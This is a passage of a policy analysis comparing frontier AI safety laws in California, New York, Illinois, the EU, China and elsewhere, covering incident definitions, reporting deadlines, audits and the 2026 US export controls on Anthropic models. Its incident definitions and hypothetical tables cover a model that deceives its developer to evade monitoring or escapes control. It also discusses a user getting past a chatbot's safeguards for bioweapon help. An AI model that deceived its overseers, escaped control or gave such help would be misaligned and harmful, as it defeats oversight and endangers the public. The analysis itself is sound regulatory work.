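In the three state laws, a "catastrophic risk" has to pass two tests. One concerns the cause, which must be among the dangers in the table. The other concerns the size of the harm. A single incident must threaten either

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property.

The risk must also be foreseeable, and the model must materially contribute to the harm. CSIS summarises the thresholds as 50 to 100 deaths "and" $1 billion in damage, but the laws require only one of the two, and serious injuries count as well as deaths. An attack that badly injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet a threshold of 50.

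Legislators have changed these figures over time. CSIS found that earlier versions of the bills set the figure for deaths at 100, and that SB 53 and the later texts reduced it to 50. The vetoed SB 1047 had a lower figure for damage, $500 million, and included other grave harms to public safety and security.

The words "single incident" could exclude some very large harms. If a model working alone defrauded 40,000 people of $30,000 each, the total loss would be

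40,000 × $30,000 = $1.2 billion.

The total loss is above the threshold if the whole fraud counts as one incident, but each theft is far below it. The definitions give no rule for counting a long campaign with many victims. New York's law excludes a fall in share value from property damage, so a company whose market value dropped by $2 billion after a cyberattack could not count that loss.

The laws also leave out some risks. A developer doesn't have to count information that anyone could get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion is reasonable for a fact in a textbook, but it is harder to apply when a model collects scattered facts, corrects a user's mistakes and explains what to do next, because that help may not be public even if every fact is. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

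The EU AI Act defines systemic risk without a casualty figure. The risk must be connected to the most advanced models, significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The relevant harms include harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. This definition lets the EU consider damage that is hard to measure in deaths or money, but it also leaves more room for argument about how large the harm must be.

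CSIS compares the states' figures of 50 people and $1 billion with the EU's definition of a "serious incident" and concludes that the EU covers a much wider range of harm. The conclusion is broadly right, but these definitions have different purposes. Catastrophic risk is mainly what developers must plan for, and a serious incident is something that has already happened. A fairer comparison is with the states' "critical safety incident", which doesn't always require a catastrophe. It covers four situations:

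- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Here is how both definitions would apply to some imaginary events:

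| Event | Critical safety incident in the state laws? | Serious incident under the EU Code? |
|---|---|---|
| A model escapes control and one person dies | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot's advice leads to one death, with no loss of control | No | Yes |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes |
| A model permanently disables part of a power network, causing $200 million in damage but no injuries | No, unless it also deceived its developer | Yes |
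| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, and nobody is hurt | Yes, if this materially increases catastrophic risk | Probably not, unless it also causes a serious security breach or another listed harm |

The EU's definition is wider in most of these cases, but not the last. The state laws treat some deception as an incident before it has hurt anyone, which could warn officials early about a model that is hard to control. They are much less useful for early warning of theft, because if a criminal group stole the weights of one of the world's most capable models, the theft would not count as a critical safety incident until it led to death, injury or a catastrophe.

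These definitions may also help explain why SB 53 did not cover the 2026 hack by OpenAI's systems, which Pho reported. A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage counts only if it involves a specific kind of deception.

### Testing the AI Act against nine malicious uses

*Risk without borders*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, tests how well the AI Act deals with people who use AI to cause harm on purpose. It takes nine malicious uses from policy reports, academic work and known incidents, then looks for provisions in the Act that address each one. It finds that the Act barely covers four, partly covers four and extensively covers one.

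| Malicious use | Coverage in the AI Act | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Barely | Weapons conventions and criminal law; named in the Code |
| AI that someone deliberately releases to do harm | Barely | The Code names loss of control, a related risk |
| Autonomous weapons | Barely, as military use is outside the Act | International efforts |
| Concentration of power | Barely | Competition rules for large digital companies, in part |
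| Disinformation and persuasion | Partly | Digital Services Act; the Code names manipulation |
| Fake and abusive content | Partly | Law on non-consensual intimate images; new bans in the AI Act |
| Fraud and scams | Partly | Criminal law |
| Cyberattacks | Partly | Criminal law and the Cyber Resilience Act; named in the Code |
| State surveillance and oppression | Extensively | The Act's own bans, for example on social scoring |

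The Elcano Royal Institute found only general duties in the EU AI Act that might help against biological weapons, such as managing risks and reporting incidents for models with systemic risk. Its assessment of cyberattacks is similar. The Act requires developers to protect high-risk systems against attacks, but barely addresses people who use AI to attack others.

The Elcano analysis doesn't discuss the Code of Practice, which explicitly names several of these dangers. The Act's preamble also mentions weapons and offensive cyber abilities among the risks from general-purpose models. A developer of a model with systemic risk would therefore find it hard to argue that it didn't need to consider biological weapons. But a preamble only helps people interpret a law, and the Code is voluntary. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the Future of Life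 Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. A company that doesn't sign still has to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it can propose its own way of doing so.

The Code also covers only general-purpose models. The small biology model in the previous section isn't one, though it could be useful to someone making a weapon, so the Elcano finding still applies to it.

The other reply is that much of this conduct was already illegal. The Elcano Royal Institute itself says the EU deliberately avoided repeating older laws, because making a biological weapon or running a scam is a crime whether or not the criminal uses AI. On this view, other European laws may still cover a harmful use that the AI Act leaves out. But criminal law mostly targets offenders, often after the harm is done, and gives developers little reason to make their models safer. Elcano also argues that AI makes crimes easier and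 more rewarding, so the threat of prosecution may deter fewer people.

This reply matters a great deal if the question is whether Europeans have legal protection. It matters less for the Elcano analysis, which is about whether other countries should use the AI Act as a model, because a government that copied the Act would not get the EU's criminal, competition and online-safety laws along with it.

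The analysis finds two further weaknesses that affect several malicious uses. The Act doesn't regulate people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so it relies on developers to make misuse harder. Its risk-management duties also depend on "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which companies may interpret narrowly. In an American court case about ChatGPT and self-harm, for example, OpenAI argued that the use was unauthorised or unforeseeable.

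The counts of four, four and one would make a poor score because they give concentration of power the same weight as biological weapons and include military uses that the EU left to its member states. The line between "barely" and "partly" is also inexact, so another analyst could reasonably move cyberattacks from one group to the other.

The Elcano entry for fake and abusive content is now partly out of date. Its author criticized the Act for doing nothing specific about intimate images made without consent or AI-generated child sexual abuse material, beyond requiring labels that people can easily remove. New bans in the Act have covered both since 2 December 2026. They also cover AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude or sexual images of real people without their consent. A ban is a much stronger measure than a label, because such images harm victims even when everyone knows they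 are fake.

The ban also shows that the EU can name a specific harmful use. This is easier for an app with one harmful purpose than for a general model, which may help thousands of medical researchers for every person who wants to misuse it.

### Controls outside AI law

Some of the most useful controls on AI-assisted weapons don't mention AI. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. In synthesis screening, these companies check each order for dangerous material and confirm that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. Screening works the same whether the customer got help from a chatbot, an open-weight model, a specialised biology model or a book, so it can reduce the danger from models that fall below every compute threshold.

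The main weakness is that screening is only as good as its coverage. A customer whom one company turns away may find another that doesn't check. The US, the UK and the EU have each taken a different approach:

- **United States:** In April 2024, the White House published a screening framework under President Biden's AI order. It told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but it didn't bind private buyers. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14292 told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.
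- **United Kingdom:** The government issued guidance in October 2024 for companies that sell synthetic DNA and for their customers. The guidance is voluntary.
- **European Union:** In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty. A proposal binds nobody until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

These rules have been changing, so a company that makes or buys DNA would need to check for later versions. On paper, the EU's proposal is the strongest of the three because it would apply to companies whether or not their customers have public funding. Voluntary guidance can still help, since responsible companies may want a common standard, but it has the least effect on the companies that cause the most concern.

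Cyberattacks have no step equivalent to a DNA order, which someone can screen and block. The closest alternative is to make software harder to attack. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products, though most don't apply until December 2027. Like DNA screening, these requirements protect people regardless of which AI model an attacker uses, or whether they use one at all.

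### A biological weapon that nobody makes

In a hypothetical case, a man with no scientific training wants to make a biological weapon. He gets past the safeguards of a widely available chatbot, which gives him useful help that he couldn't have found by himself. The police arrest him before he makes anything, and nobody is hurt. The model is large enough, and its developer rich enough, for the strictest rules in each place to apply.

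| Regime | Does it name this danger? | Does the event count as an incident? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, if the help was expert-level | No |
| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | Yes, if the help was expert-level | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | No; it is a "near miss" |
| China | Yes, in voluntary guidance | Possibly, under the Interim Measures |
| US Executive Order 14409 | No | No |
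| South Korea | Not specifically; it has general duties to manage risk | Unclear |
| Japan, UK, Singapore, India | Not in a law for frontier models | Not under such a law |

This danger is first on California's list, so the developer should have planned for it. But what happened fits none of the state's four kinds of critical safety incident. Nobody died or was injured, no catastrophe took place, and although the user deceived the model, the model did not deceive its developer. The result is the same under New York's definition and under the text that the Illinois Senate passed.

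The developer could even dispute whether the conversation shows a catastrophic risk. The man found the help useful, but "expert-level" is a higher standard. The developer might also argue that the information was already public. Prosecutors would have to show what the model added, which may be difficult without publishing the details they want to keep secret.

The event is a "near miss" under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI*, meaning that a serious incident could have happened but did not. Under the Code, developers should include patterns they have noticed, such as data on near misses, when they report a serious incident, but the reporting timetable has no separate entry for a near miss. The arrest might still require the developer to reconsider whether its model's risk was acceptable and to update the safety report it gives the AI Office.

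China's binding rules may come closest to covering the event, although they don't mention biological weapons. Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires companies to act when they discover illegal content or a user who is breaking the law, and to report it to the authorities. This duty applies even if no one has been hurt, but only once the company notices the problem. Other governments may not want to copy the rule, because it comes from a system designed largely to control what people read and write.

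The man himself could face prosecution in many of these countries. American federal law, for example, makes it a crime to attempt to develop a biological weapon, whatever tools the person uses. If he had tried to order DNA, a company that screens its customers might have stopped him. But the authorities would not necessarily learn from either the prosecution or the screening that the chatbot's safeguards had failed, or that other people could get past them in the same way.

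Legislators could close this gap by treating serious near misses as incidents. Deciding which ones are serious is difficult, because students, doctors and novelists ask chatbots about diseases every day. A duty to report every worrying conversation would overwhelm officials with harmless ones and intrude on users' privacy. A narrower rule could cover only cases where the developer's own experts conclude that the model gave someone real help towards a weapon. It would have covered the man in this example, provided the developer found the conversation.

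## What must developers do, and what must they report?

The EU and the American states mostly let developers of frontier models decide how to make them safe, but require them to write a plan and follow it. China tests what a chatbot produces before the public can use it. The EU and state rules differ mainly in what they require after an incident. Depending on the incident and the jurisdiction, a developer may have between 24 hours and 15 days to report it, or may not have to report it.

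### Four common duties

CSIS compared nine frontier AI texts and found four duties in all of them. Developers must write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks of their models and reduce the risks they find.

A safety framework is a company's written plan for dealing with severe risks. The California Legislature listed ten subjects that the framework must cover, such as how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, how it responds if so, and how it protects unreleased weights. New York and Illinois use almost the same list, although the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a description "in detail". For example, a framework posted by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, sorts risks into tiers, sets standards for the teams that test models, and estimates when models will reach higher tiers.

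All three states let developers set their own danger thresholds. One developer might decide that a model is too risky without extra safeguards if it helps untrained people complete half the steps of a laboratory test. Another might choose three-quarters, and both could comply with the law. But each must follow the framework it has written, and the state can fine a large developer that doesn't.

Large developers in these states must post the framework on their websites and review it every year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. They may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must generally describe what kind of information they removed and why. The final Illinois text uses the same compute and revenue tests as California's, so mostly the same companies will have these duties in all three states. Illinois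 doesn't require a framework until 2028, however.

The EU's provisions on publication are weaker than the CSIS list suggests. Companies that follow the Code give their documents to the Commission's AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they publish high-level summaries only when needed to reduce risks, and not for models considered "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. California is stricter than the EU on this point, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* draws the same contrast.

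Developers assess risks by testing what their models can do, for example by asking a model to plan an experiment and having biologists mark the answer. In the three states, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model. A large developer's report summarises its risk assessments and their results. Smaller frontier developers can publish a shorter report with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. This rule also applies in New York, so a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue still has some duties there.

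Large developers must also assess the risks of models they use only inside the company, and normally send state officials a summary every three months. This matters because a company may use its most capable model for months before selling it. Under the EU Code, the main document is a Safety and Security Model Report. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that developers must send this report to the AI Office before the model goes on the market.

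Mitigation means whatever the developer does to reduce the risks, such as blocking dangerous questions, checking who its customers are, or releasing a model to only a few of them. The states let each company choose its measures. CSIS found that none of the newer state bills revived the shutdown requirement in SB 1047.

### Where the duties differ

Despite these similarities, the laws differ on who checks a developer's work and what happens to its records. The table covers the three state laws and the EU Code.

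| Subject | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Disclose how far outside evaluators took part | Same as California | Annual audit of compliance from 2028 | Outside testing of models, with exceptions |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff | Nothing in the RAISE Act | Protection for safety staff | Basic measures, alongside a separate EU directive |
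| Unreleased weights | Describe security practices | Same as California | Same as California, from 2028 | State which attackers the security must withstand |
| Records | Blacked-out information for 5 years | Same as California | Same as California; audit reports for as long as a model is deployed, plus 5 years | Safety records for 10 years; incident reports for 5 |

According to CSIS, the usual American retention period is the life of the model plus five years. Among the final statutes, only Illinois's sets a similar period, and only for audit reports. Under California's SB 53, a developer that published its framework without redactions would have no general duty to keep the supporting test results.

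### Audits and outside testing

An audit checks whether a company has followed its rules, while an outside evaluation tests the model. Accounts of the laws often confuse the two. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as requiring "safety audits of frontier AI models", but the text from the Illinois General Assembly requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". An auditor could therefore find a company fully compliant with a weak framework.

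The Illinois audit is still the strictest outside check in the three states. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must see the unredacted documents, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The audit report must list any material departures from the rules and assess whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

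Finding auditors may be difficult. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the required independence. With only a few large developers to audit, one client could also provide much of an auditor's income. The law bans payment for a favourable result, but the hope of being rehired could still influence an auditor.

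California's legislators dropped a proposal to require yearly audits from 2030, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The final law only requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, so a developer could lawfully report that it used none. New York's legislators also removed audits from their bill, along with whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

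The EU Code is closer to what many safety researchers want because it has independent experts test the model itself. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the commitment that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" will conduct evaluations in addition to the company's own. The Code exempts models similar to one already considered safe enough, and developers that can't find suitable experts. The second exemption could matter a good deal while few people outside the leading companies know how to test for dangerous biological or cyber abilities.

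### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person who knows that a company hid a bad test result. California and Illinois prohibit frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates on their response. They must share the reports with their directors and officers at least quarterly, except with those the employee has accused.

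The special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and comes across a worrying result by chance might not qualify. Other state whistleblower laws may still protect the engineer, at least for reporting a violation. SB 1047 would have also covered some contractors and subcontractors.

California's whistleblower chapter covers dangers from any foundation model, not only those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A safety employee at a frontier developer could therefore be protected when reporting a danger from one of its smaller models. Illinois covers only dangers from frontier models.

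California also makes it easier for employees to win a case. If an employee shows that the report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The Illinois AI law has no such rule, although the state's general Whistleblower Act still applies.

New York's final law leaves whistleblower protection to other legislation. In the EU, the Code mentions it only briefly, as part of a healthy risk culture, but CSIS notes that the EU's whistleblowing directive also applies and is already quite strict. Comparing only the AI documents would therefore understate how well European employees are protected.

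### Protecting the weights

All three states require frameworks to describe how the company protects unreleased weights from outsiders and its own staff, but none sets a minimum level of security.

Companies following the EU Code must write a "Security Goal" that names the attackers they intend to withstand, including outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders and any others they expect. Officials can then check for gaps. If a company expects foreign spies to target its model but has designed its security only against ordinary criminals, its own documents should show this. CSIS was surprised that Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law had no comparable security measures, because model weights are so valuable to developers.

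### When a developer must report an incident

The EU Code has the most detailed timetable. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. For general-purpose models, Article 55 of the AI Act only requires reporting "without undue delay", so a company that hasn't signed the Code must still report, but without these fixed deadlines. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* attributes the two- and five-day limits to the Act itself, but for these models they come from the Code.

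California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

In a hypothetical case, a large developer sells a closed model in Europe and the United States and has signed the Code. On 1 February 2027 (day 0), it discovers that criminals have copied the model's weights. On 10 February (day 9), the criminals use the copy to attack a hospital, and several patients are seriously injured. The developer learns of the attack and the injuries the same day.

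| Regime | Deadline for reporting the theft | Deadline for reporting the injuries |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 6 February | 25 February, or 12 February if the attack also seriously disrupted critical infrastructure |
| New York | None | 13 February |
| Illinois | None | 13 February |
| California | None | 25 February |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No fixed deadline | No fixed deadline |
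| China's Interim Measures | No fixed deadline for stolen weights | No fixed deadline |
| Japan, UK, Singapore | None in an AI law for frontier models | None in an AI law for frontier models |
| US Executive Order 14409 | None; voluntary for developers | None; voluntary for developers |

The first column has no state deadlines because, under the states' definition, the theft became an incident only when someone was hurt. California might not learn of the theft until day 24, when the criminals would have had the model for more than three weeks. If more patients were in imminent danger, the 24-hour rule would bring the American deadline forward to 11 February, still ten days after the developer discovered the theft.

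Errors in secondary accounts could lead companies to miss legal deadlines. CSIS gives the ordinary Illinois reporting deadline as 15 days, so a company relying on its comparison could report twelve days late. CSIS also says California's law applies from January 2027, a year after the law took effect.

Other laws could require faster reports. China's cybersecurity rules give many network operators four hours to report more serious incidents, and South Korea gives online service providers 24 hours to report an intrusion. Whether a theft of model weights qualifies would depend on the details. Data-protection laws could also apply if the thieves took personal information.

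The EU would also learn more about what happened. A report under the Code covers the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it, the root cause and what the developer has done since (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The developer then has to send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

The state forms require much less: the date, why the event qualifies and a short description, with a space to note whether it involved internal use. New York could require more, because its law lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules on further reporting. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) also highlights this power.

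The public won't see the individual state reports, which are exempt from disclosure under public-records laws. Instead, state officials will publish anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Secrecy may encourage companies to be frank about security flaws, but it also makes it harder for outside researchers to learn from an accident.

### China's checks before launch

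China's main check comes before the public can use a service. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The process works roughly like this:

1. The company checks its training data for illegal content, prepares a list of banned keywords and writes a bank of test questions.
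2. It tests the model, or hires someone to do so, and writes a security assessment.
3. It submits the assessment and supporting documents to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can run its own tests.
4. The national office reviews the filing. If it accepts the filing, the company can launch the service.

A 2024 technical document, since replaced by a national standard, shows how specific the content tests are. It listed 31 kinds of risk and required at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of 1,000 questions had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. It could refuse no more than 5% of a sample of harmless questions, so a company couldn't pass with a chatbot that refused to discuss anything sensitive.

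Brookings describes the Chinese approach as more prescriptive and centralised than California's. A Chinese company is given a target, and officials can see its results before launch, whereas a Californian developer chooses its own tests. But the Chinese tests concentrate on political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. None of the 31 kinds of risk they covered was specifically about helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, so a high score is weak evidence that a model is safe from dual-use misuse.

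### South Korea and the voluntary approaches

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies whose systems reach a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, and to set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. This resembles the Western model, except that the reports are mainly for the ministry and the Act doesn't require companies to publish a safety framework.

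Other governments ask for similar measures without compelling companies to adopt them. Under Japan's AI Promotion Act, businesses are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the country's guidelines recommend that they assess risks and share information about them. Singapore's framework for generative AI recommends outside testing, security measures and incident reporting. Neither country sets a binding deadline for frontier developers to report incidents, so the government may have to rely on voluntary reports when companies have the most reason to withhold them.

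The UK relies partly on the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and on testing agreements between developers and its AI Security Institute. It has also written a voluntary code on AI cybersecurity. In the *Government response on cyber security for AI*, ministers promised "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems", but the UK still had no such law in August 2026.

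### The American commitments of September 2026

The US federal government has moved towards audits without legislation. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the six companies in President Trump's voluntary accord of 29 September (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

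The audits could begin a year before those in Illinois, but the companies will have to choose auditors a month before the standards are due. Missing a deadline would not by itself break the law. The accord's value will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and whether anyone outside the company learns what they find.

Federal standards could eventually replace some state duties. California and New York can let developers meet an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's. Illinois can accept federal rules in place of its whole AI law, but only if they also require independent audits. California's statute allows only federal laws, regulations and guidance, so Brookings is mistaken in giving the EU AI Act as an example of what the state might accept.

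### Trusting companies and checking them

In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues defend California's approach as "trust but verify". They argue that legislators who act too soon may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave society unprotected. Companies know the most about their models, so SB 53 trusts them to design safety measures and makes them disclose the evidence. Officials can then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better laws.

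A reasonable argument for flexible rules is that nobody yet knows the best way to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and a test written into law in 2025 might already be useless. Publishing frameworks also lets outside experts compare companies and notice when one weakens its framework. The state laws ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives companies a reason to be careful about what they publish.

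Critics object that companies are writing their own standards. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the EU Code, argues that companies should not "grade their own homework". The problem is worse when a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, because vague promises are then legally safer. A developer that commits to stop work at a clear danger threshold takes on more legal risk than a competitor that only promises to "consider appropriate measures".

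Evidence from voluntary frameworks partly supports the critics. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks like biological or cyber terrorism. A separate tracker of the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B– and other leading developers a C or worse. These grades show that companies can adopt frameworks without doing all the testing that outsiders consider necessary. But they reflect the graders' own standards and mostly predate the state laws, so they aren't evidence that SB 53 has failed.

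The report's list of authors shows how few people work on these questions. Two of its writers have since changed jobs: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen now works at the California office that receives incident reports. The adviser Dean Ball has joined OpenAI. The report discloses all three moves, and they don't make its argument wrong. But if experts regularly move between developers, regulators and the groups that assess them, it will be harder to find auditors whom everyone accepts as independent.

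Verification is also the less developed half of the approach. California requires no audit and defines incidents narrowly, so officials could miss some of the evidence the law was meant to produce. The Carnegie paper itself calls for California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

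## Can a government block a model's release or export?

China can refuse to let a company offer an AI service to the public, and the EU can make a developer withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model. No American law gives the federal government a general power to do either. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law against two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched them off for all customers, including Americans. The UK can ask a developer to delay a release but has no AI law to compel it.

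### Four powers over a model

People use "licensing" loosely for several powers that apply at different times. An approval rule requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. A right to test lets officials examine a model, but a worrying result doesn't by itself stop the release. A recall power lets officials make a developer restrict or withdraw a model already in use. Export controls require a licence to send a model abroad and, in some countries, to share it with foreigners inside the country.

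| Jurisdiction | Approval before release | Government testing | Restriction or recall | Export control on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal | None in statute | Voluntary | No general power | Used against two models in June 2026 |
| EU | None for general-purpose models | The Commission can demand access | The Commission can require it | General dual-use rules |
| China | Needed for most public chatbots | Officials can test before launch | Officials can suspend a service | Licences for listed technologies |
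| UK | None | By agreement | None in AI law | General dual-use rules |

Which power a government uses matters most for open-weight models. A recall does little once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, and export law mostly exempts published software. Only approval before release could reliably keep such a model out of circulation. But an approval rule delays harmless models too, and officials can judge only the version they are given. Tech Policy Press argues that officials should also watch for later changes to a model, how its developer releases it and how widely people use it.

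### The American events of April to July 2026

No law required Anthropic to limit the release of Mythos Preview in April. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes "a remarkable shift" in the policy debate after the announcement, most noticeably among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national-security risks from AI.

According to the James Madison Institute, in 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release, and many other leading developers later agreed to do the same. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, called for a more formal arrangement in which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. A leaked draft had reportedly set the period at 90 days. American Courant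 quotes the order as disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

The government acted much more forcefully ten days later, on 12 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. Such a letter tells a single exporter that it needs a licence for a particular item, and officials can send one without first publishing a rule for the whole industry. Anthropic had just released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for the general public. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence before exporting either model or transferring it to any foreign person in the world, including its own foreign employees.

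The letter didn't prohibit Americans from using the models. But an online service can't easily tell which of its users are foreign, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. The export control therefore cut off access inside the United States as well.

The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The reason for the letter is also unclear. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says that Amazon's report of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) apparently prompted the decision, and that the decision was not based on formal tests or agreed danger thresholds.

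According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the Commerce Department based the controls on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that covers emerging and foundational technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. His reading of the law is open to challenge because the section concerns technologies that an interagency process has identified.

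According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its next models, GPT-5.6, only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. The Commerce Department also let Anthropic release its models to specific trusted partners.

Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* reports that the department ended the controls on 30 June. They had lasted 18 days, and Anthropic's customers regained access on 1 July. Lutnick based the decision on his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means an item reaching someone who shouldn't have it.

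### Does the United States now license models?

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise calls the early-access framework "voluntary" in name only. A developer can legally refuse to share a model, but it knows the government has already forced a competitor's best models offline. It may also depend on the same officials for export licences or federal contracts.

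The disclaimer in the June order still has legal effect, since a developer that releases a model without sharing it first doesn't violate the order. Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without statutory authority, and that the courts would quickly stop one. This argument is persuasive about the order but less so about the letter to Anthropic, which cited a statute. Congress also exempted most decisions under the 2018 export law from ordinary judicial review, so a company challenging such a letter would have to rely on narrower arguments, such as that the letter violates the Constitution.

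"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. It is less certain that every developer of a frontier model now needs permission, because the known cases come from a few weeks in one summer. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but kept it secret, and was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore can't check what the administration asks of developers under the framework or what happens to one that declines.

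A normal licensing system would at least tell companies what to submit, how officials will judge it and where to appeal. Transformer calls the June action the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release. It also notes that the government's relationship with Anthropic was already bad, which made it hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to hurt the company. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

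The James Madison Institute also opposes a statutory power. It argues that any government control over releases will eventually become a political tool. It favours Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier's proposal that developers share models with CAISI a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. The June events show that political misuse is a danger even without a licensing statute, and a statute could limit it by requiring published standards and court review. American courts may require such limits anyway. If they treat a model's software or outputs as protected speech, a licensing law would need clear criteria and quick decisions, and the government would have to justify each refusal.

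### The EU, China and the UK

The EU doesn't approve general-purpose models before release. A company following the Code of Practice has to send the AI Office its safety report first, but doesn't have to wait for a reply.

The Commission's main powers come later. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance if the documents it has received are not enough. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, or restrict its availability, and may first hold talks in which the developer offers binding commitments. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

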